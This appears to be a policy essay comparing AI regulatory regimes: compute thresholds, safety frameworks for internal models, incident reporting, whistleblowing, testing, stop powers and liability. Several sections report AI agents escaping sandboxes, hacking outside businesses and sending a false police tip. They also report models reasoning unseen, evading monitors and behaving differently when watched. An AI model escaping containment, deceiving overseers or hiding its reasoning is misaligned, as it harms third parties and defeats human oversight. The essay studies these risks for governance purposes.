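If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act when a piece of AI work cost $47,000, the same work would cost $1,000 by the time government evaluators had to start. A developer or a criminal with a fixed budget could then run 47 times as many agents of the same ability.

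The 47-fold figure is an average, and individual results vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example in which the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another, which would be about 121-fold and six-fold over 18 months. Benchmarks are also tidier than real work, so the cost of a real research project may fall more slowly.

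A duty to report a break-in makes as much sense when agents are cheap as when they are expensive. Delay does the most harm to rules that depend on a fixed number, such as a threshold or the size of an inspection team. Fifty inspectors might cope with a company that runs 10,000 agents, but not with one that runs 470,000.

### A threshold that stays still

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure measures the price of running a finished model, whereas a compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train one. The price can fall because chips get cheaper or suppliers cut their profits, and neither change makes a training run smaller. The figure therefore can't be used directly to estimate how long a compute threshold will last.

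For that, we need the rate at which training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure it: how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, and how much more capability a developer gets from the same compute. The first is more useful here. If a model needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer can train an equally capable model with

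**C = C₀ ÷ rᵗ**

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 for *r*. Suppose that in January 2027 a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one. The table shows how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model 14 months later, in March 2028.

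| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in March 2028 | American threshold (10²⁶) | EU threshold (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | Catches it | Catches it |
| 10-fold | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | Misses it | Catches it |
| 60-fold | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Misses it | Misses it |

At the slowest rate, both thresholds still work in March 2028, and the American one would continue to cover such a model until early 2029. At the fastest rate, the American threshold would stop covering it after about seven months. The slowest rate is the older and more familiar estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

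But the same paper warns that improving training methods is intellectual work, which AI might take over relatively early. If the developers are right about automated research, *r* should therefore rise, and a fixed threshold would become outdated fastest when a regulator most needed it.

Compute thresholds would still be of some use. The first company to build a dangerous model will probably be one of the leaders, using about as much compute as it can get, so a threshold will apply to it. The threshold will miss a company that builds an equivalent model with less compute a year later. Lawmakers can address this for a while by lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators need the power to revise thresholds quickly, as the Commission can do by delegated act. California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature once a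 year.

Each time regulators lower the compute threshold, the rules cover more small developers, and regulators cannot keep lowering it indefinitely. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. No regulator could monitor every such chip. Long before that point, regulators would need to add a second trigger based on what a model can do.

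The revenue test would cover the imagined company, but it could miss a small laboratory whose AI agents do the work of a thousand researchers. Counting research spending, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed, would be better. If research also gets cheaper, though, the spending threshold will have to fall.

### A safety plan for a model that changes every day

The American state laws do well on timing and coverage. All three will require safety frameworks by January 2028, and a company that gives a model to 100,000 research agents surely counts as using it "extensively internally". Enforcement is harder because the state can hold a company only to what that company promised.

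Kwon and Casper add that even a company with a good plan would have difficulty assessing an internal model, because there may be no fixed version to test. Products that customers depend on are released in versions, which an assessor can test before launch. But a company can fine-tune an internal model daily on its own code, connect it to other systems, and split it into variants that then develop separately.

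In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then modifies it every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose. The quarterly summaries that the state receives, which Kwon and Casper call "periodic snapshots of moving targets", contain none of the underlying test data.

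The EU's code handles this better because it ties new evaluations to events, such as a model gaining access to new tools or using more computing power while it works. Pistillo notes that the code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But the provider still decides whether a change is material, so many small changes might never trigger an evaluation.

Lawmakers could fix much of this by tying reassessment to events that leave the company little to interpret. For instance, a developer might have to reassess a model before first letting it start training runs without approval, or whenever the number of copies doing research grows tenfold. An inspector could check both in the company's records. With triggers like these and a minimum standard for what a framework contains, the state laws would pass the test.

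### How anyone outside would find out

Officials can't enforce a rule against a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To show that it has authority over an internal model, a regulator needs to know how much compute went into it and what the company uses it for, but it often can't demand those facts until it has done so. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have let officials request a model's code, training data and weights, but they would still have had to know which company to ask.

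**Registration** partly solves this. Officials can learn from New York's disclosure statements, which developers must renew every two years, which companies to watch but not what models those companies have. The EU's notice under Article 52 identifies the model and can arrive before training begins. It may be the best early warning in any of the laws for a model its developer plans to sell in Europe. New York could match it by requiring a short notice for each model, giving the date internal use starts. China's filing rule wouldn't help, because it applies only to services for the public.

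**Incident reporting** in the EU covers a model's whole life, so a serious cybersecurity breach counts as an incident even if the model is never released. Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, officials there might hear nothing about the imagined company, because the copies have hurt nobody and the company itself first judges whether any deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

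Incidents from this year, listed in *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), show how much such a definition can miss. OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and independent researchers later discovered the attack. Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. In California, a false police tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless somebody got hurt or the agent had also deceived Anthropic. Removing the injury condition and adding near misses would fix the state laws.

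Even under a well-written reporting duty, officials learn only about failures. Kwon and Casper argue that officials don't see what normal work inside the company looks like, so they have nothing to compare a worrying change with.

**Whistleblower protection** would still work, but only barely. It doesn't depend on a model's release or on the quality of a test, and it has applied in California since January. An engineer who notices the altered training runs can tell the authorities that week. The law's main defect is that it protects only employees who work on severe risks.

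Whistleblower protection could become less effective if AI agents do most of the research, because fewer people will see the work closely enough to notice anything wrong. A laboratory where 2,000 researchers once read one another's code might have 200 people reading weekly summaries. Kwon and Casper observe that a whistleblower already has to recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their career. Extending protection to every employee and contractor would help, but it would have no effect where nobody had seen the problem.

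### Testing models that are harder to watch

A government test could still work if it were compulsory and done before the company's own staff used the model, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. AISI, which has tested more frontier models than most governments, has found a reason to expect less from such tests.

Testers and developers often use one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both, and tries to block harmful actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. In results published on 2 December, they report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

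A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
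- **Escapes.** Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The last result sounds worse than it is because it counts only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

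If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of reasoning without writing anything down, a tester has less to read and must judge it more by its answers. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. The same problem affects every provision that relies on someone detecting what went wrong. A safety framework is mostly a promise to run tests, and a company cannot report an incident that its monitors missed. AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, had warned in May that audits, monitoring and incident investigations could all become harder.

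Testing can itself go wrong. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was ready to resume most of its work around the beginning of October, after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. The pause was sensible, but if British law had required AISI's approval before a company could use a new model, Parliament would have had to decide what happened to new models during the pause.

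One response is to place testers inside AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that assessors working there can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. On-site inspection suits a model that changes daily much better than a single examination before launch. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports stronger public institutions for testing models before deployment, but an inspector would have had to be on site already to catch the summer's escapes.

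### Stopping the model, or suing afterwards

If a whistleblower did alert the authorities in March, no existing power would clearly let them stop the model. The European Commission can request a model's withdrawal from the market, and Chinese law lets officials suspend a service, but this model is not on the market or running as a service. The US Commerce Department could perhaps use export controls, as it did with Claude Fable 5, to bar the company's foreign staff from using the model, but the American staff and the 100,000 copies could continue working.

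The power to stop is nevertheless worth amending, because officials know where developers' data centres are, and stopping a model that runs only there is physically possible. Lawmakers would have to extend the power to training and internal use, and require developers to build a working way to shut everything down, as SB 1047 would have done. They might also require the company to stop without waiting for an order after certain events, such as an agent gaining access to a training run it had no permission to change, because the copies would keep working while an official read a report and consulted a lawyer. None of these powers would help once a developer had published a model's weights.

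Liability law needs the fewest amendments to apply. It has no compute threshold or start date, and it applies whether or not the model was on sale. If the copies broke into another company's servers, that company could sue. In the imagined case, though, the copies have not yet harmed anyone outside the developer, so nobody can sue. If they later cause a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would add to the sum available, but only as much as insurers were willing to cover.

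Liability also weakens when AI is harder to monitor. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Under the Chinese court's opinion, for example, a provider of generative software is liable only if it was at fault. To prove fault, a victim would want to show what the company's staff could have noticed and when, and the best evidence is often the agent's written reasoning.

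## What rules written for transformative AI cost if the developers are wrong

Suppose instead that by 2036 AI can do remarkable work, but hospitals, courts and factories have adopted it about as slowly as they adopted computers, and nobody has lost control of a dangerous model. A government that began licensing models in 2027 would have spent nine years guarding against something that did not happen. After the results of 2026, the developers are more likely to be wrong about how soon models will change the economy, or whether people will lose control of them, than about what models can do.

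### Limiting who may hold the technology

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two ways to deal with severe risks. *Nonproliferation* limits how many people and companies can get powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on publishing models' weights. *Resilience* prepares society to withstand a shock, whoever causes it.

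They doubt that nonproliferation, or keeping capable models away from the wrong people, can work for long. Many organisations already know how to build such models, criminals can ignore licensing rules, and as training gets cheaper, officials would have to watch ever more computers. They also think nonproliferation would do harm. In the 2000s, worms aimed at Microsoft Windows spread widely because so many computers ran it. If licensing left three models running most of a country's banks and hospitals, an attacker who learned to manipulate one of them could strike all its users. A country that relied on nonproliferation would also be badly placed if someone stole a model. The market for frontier models is already concentrated without licensing, though, so licensing would be responsible only for concentrating it further.

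Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a compromise to settle the matter, because some measures that help in one future do harm in the other. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend promoting open models "cautiously" and being ready to change course. They consider incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency and expert government staff to be policies nobody should regret in either future.

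According to a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, governments neglect resilience partly because they find measures against AI companies easier to justify than measures across society. If they keep neglecting it, they may be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

### Getting stuck with an early rule

Dean Ball's objection does not depend on doubting the technology. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. "Regulation invites path dependency," Ball said in the interview, meaning that early choices are hard to reverse and limit later ones.

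One of Ball's examples is a model that learns new skills after its release. Developers might achieve this by letting the model consult an enormous store of text, which would change little for regulators. Or the model might adjust its own parameters as it works, so that a safety test done at release could soon be out of date. Ball did not want to write rules that assumed either method, but does favour acting early when the problem is well defined. For example, mathematicians have very good reason to think that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so governments have already set standards for its replacement.

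The EU's AI Act shows how an early choice can be hard to reverse. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold, but only new legislation could make the Act apply to companies instead of models. It is already often unclear when a company that modifies a model has created a new one with duties of its own.

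Ball's view of open models has changed. In the 2025 interview, Ball defended them as a check on AI companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion, but admitted, "Maybe open source is actually terrible." Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and was calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI competes with those models, so the new job may explain some of the change. Still, Ball might not have agreed in 2026 with a law based on the advice Ball gave in 2025.

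Wiblin replied that the situation will never settle down, and that legislators who wait for clarity may run out of time. He thought it better to pass something early, see how it works and improve it every year. This depends on legislators returning to the law. The EU amended its AI Act within two years, but mostly to postpone it, and Congress passed only 27 laws in total in 2023.

### Who would pay

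*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports independent checks on large developers but warns that they could keep new companies out or become a box-ticking exercise. Ball used an AI tool to estimate that financial audits cost listed American companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average, though a safety audit may cost more. At that rate, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay up to $500,000. If a start-up with $5 million in revenue needed an equally thorough audit, the same fee would take a tenth of its revenue.

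A licence requirement also delays a model's release. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasted four months, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of it. The loss would be smaller if every rival had to wait as well, but an American review would not delay a Chinese company selling outside the United States.

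**Open models.** Customers who cannot get an American open model can download a Chinese one. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and the figures do not show that American restrictions caused the change. But they suggest that a ban in one country would remove fewer open models from the world than intended.

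Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes that developers warn about. An official who spends the year on superintelligence has less time for these problems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money from repairing the weak computer systems those actors would attack. The time and money lost are hard to measure, and work on catastrophic risks sometimes overlaps with work on present harms. Ball thinks the technical fixes that stop a chatbot helping with a bioweapon resemble those that stop it encouraging a teenager's suicide.

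### Harms nobody can undo

Resilience works best when society survives the first shock and learns from it. That may not be possible with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer stop. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controls on dangerous biological materials work whether or not a terrorist uses AI, but a government needs those controls in place before the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's readiness to change course on open models has a similar weakness, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

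Bad regulation can do lasting harm too. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) give nuclear power as an example. They think excessive rules made it too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. A legislature can at least repeal a licensing law, even if that takes decades.

### Bullock's case for building expertise now

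Charlie Bullock, Winter's co-author, thinks the United States can prepare for transformative AI without regulating as if it had arrived. Bullock sets out the argument in five steps:

1. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the work. It has far more money and expertise than any state, and it is the only body that can realistically run complex national security projects.
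4. It cannot build the necessary skills in days or even months.
5. It should therefore start building them now.

Someone who thinks the developers are probably wrong can still accept the first step, because it requires only a possibility. The second follows easily from the first. The third is specific to America, though a similar argument favours the Commission over the EU's member states. The record supports the fourth. Washington had to improvise when it restricted Claude Fable 5, and the EU's AI Office gained its powers over developers when it had only 40 people working on safety.

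The conclusion also depends on preparation being cheap, which it appears to be. The draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year. If the developers turned out to be wrong after ten years, the country would have spent $1 billion on experts, some of whom would have been useful anyway. Biden's reporting rule would have cost companies even less. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

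Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. This argument is too broad, since it could support nearly any AI programme with a small chance of success. Experts hired for one programme would also be unavailable for other work, such as preventing pandemics.

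Libertarians worry that officials who are given new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they leave new emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. June's order on Fable 5 is a stronger answer, because officials intervened without a suitable tool. Ball had already described the White House's intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

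The experts may also leave. One reader who responded to Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, and doubted that an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will could build an expert staff.

### Comparing the two errors

The table sets the two kinds of rulebook against the two futures. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection belong in both rulebooks.

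| | AI proves ordinary | AI proves transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules written for ordinary AI:** incident reporting and whistleblower protection | A good fit. Officials learn about everyday failures at little cost, and small firms and open models can compete. | Officials may get a warning but have no power to act on it. Some of the harm may be permanent. |
| **Rules written for transformative AI:** the same two, plus audits, licensing or a development ban | Audits waste some money, mostly at smaller firms. Licensing delays products and protects large companies. A ban gives up years of benefits. | Audits show whether companies keep their promises. Licensing can stop a dangerous model if it covers internal use. A ban buys time if other countries join it. |

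The condition on a ban is demanding. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic has said having the option to pause frontier development would be good for the world, but that Anthropic would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

A simple calculation shows which of these rules depend most on the forecast. Let *p* be the chance that the developers are right, *L* the net loss a rule prevents if they are, and *C* what it costs if they are wrong. The rule is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

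**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

If whistleblower protection prevents a loss 999 times its cost, it is worth having when *p* is above 0.1%. If a ban prevents a loss only as large as the benefits it gives up, it is worth having only when *p* is above 50%. Someone who puts *p* at 15% and someone who puts it at 75% would therefore both support the whistleblower protection but disagree about the ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a guide to policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a ban on one forecaster's value of *p*, but it is a much weaker objection to rules that impose little burden, because they pass the test on almost any guess.

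### Rules that wait, expire or change

Legislators can also write stricter rules in ways that reduce the cost of being wrong.

Winter and Bullock use the term "if-then commitment" for a duty that begins only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might send inspectors into a company once its models can complete half of all week-long research tasks unaided. If the models never reached that level, the company would not be inspected. The main objection is that someone has to measure the capability reliably. A company that wants to avoid inspection has a reason to choose tests its models fail, and AISI found that models may behave differently when monitored. The government would also have to train the inspectors before it knew whether it would need them, so an if-then commitment saves companies more than it saves taxpayers.

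A law that expires after three or five years makes legislators look at the evidence again, but if Congress is deadlocked, a useful law can lapse because nobody renews it. The Great American AI Act would have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks that was about to expire, just as AI was making such attacks easier. Bullock fears the opposite about the draft's three-year limit on state laws, that a framework designed for 2026 could stay in place indefinitely because Congress legislates so rarely.

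An agency with the power to update a law's definitions can usually change a number faster than a legislature can. That would have mattered for the $100 million cost threshold in California's SB 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. That figure leaves out earlier research, but Winter and Bullock think such a low cost would have made the threshold more or less obsolete.

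The objection to letting an agency change thresholds is that voters cannot remove its officials, and American courts have become less willing to let Congress delegate such decisions. SB 1047 probably included a fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. A legislature could compromise by letting an agency move a threshold by up to tenfold in either direction and voting on any larger change. Even a tenfold cut would not have covered DeepSeek, whose reported cost was less than a sixteenth of California's threshold.
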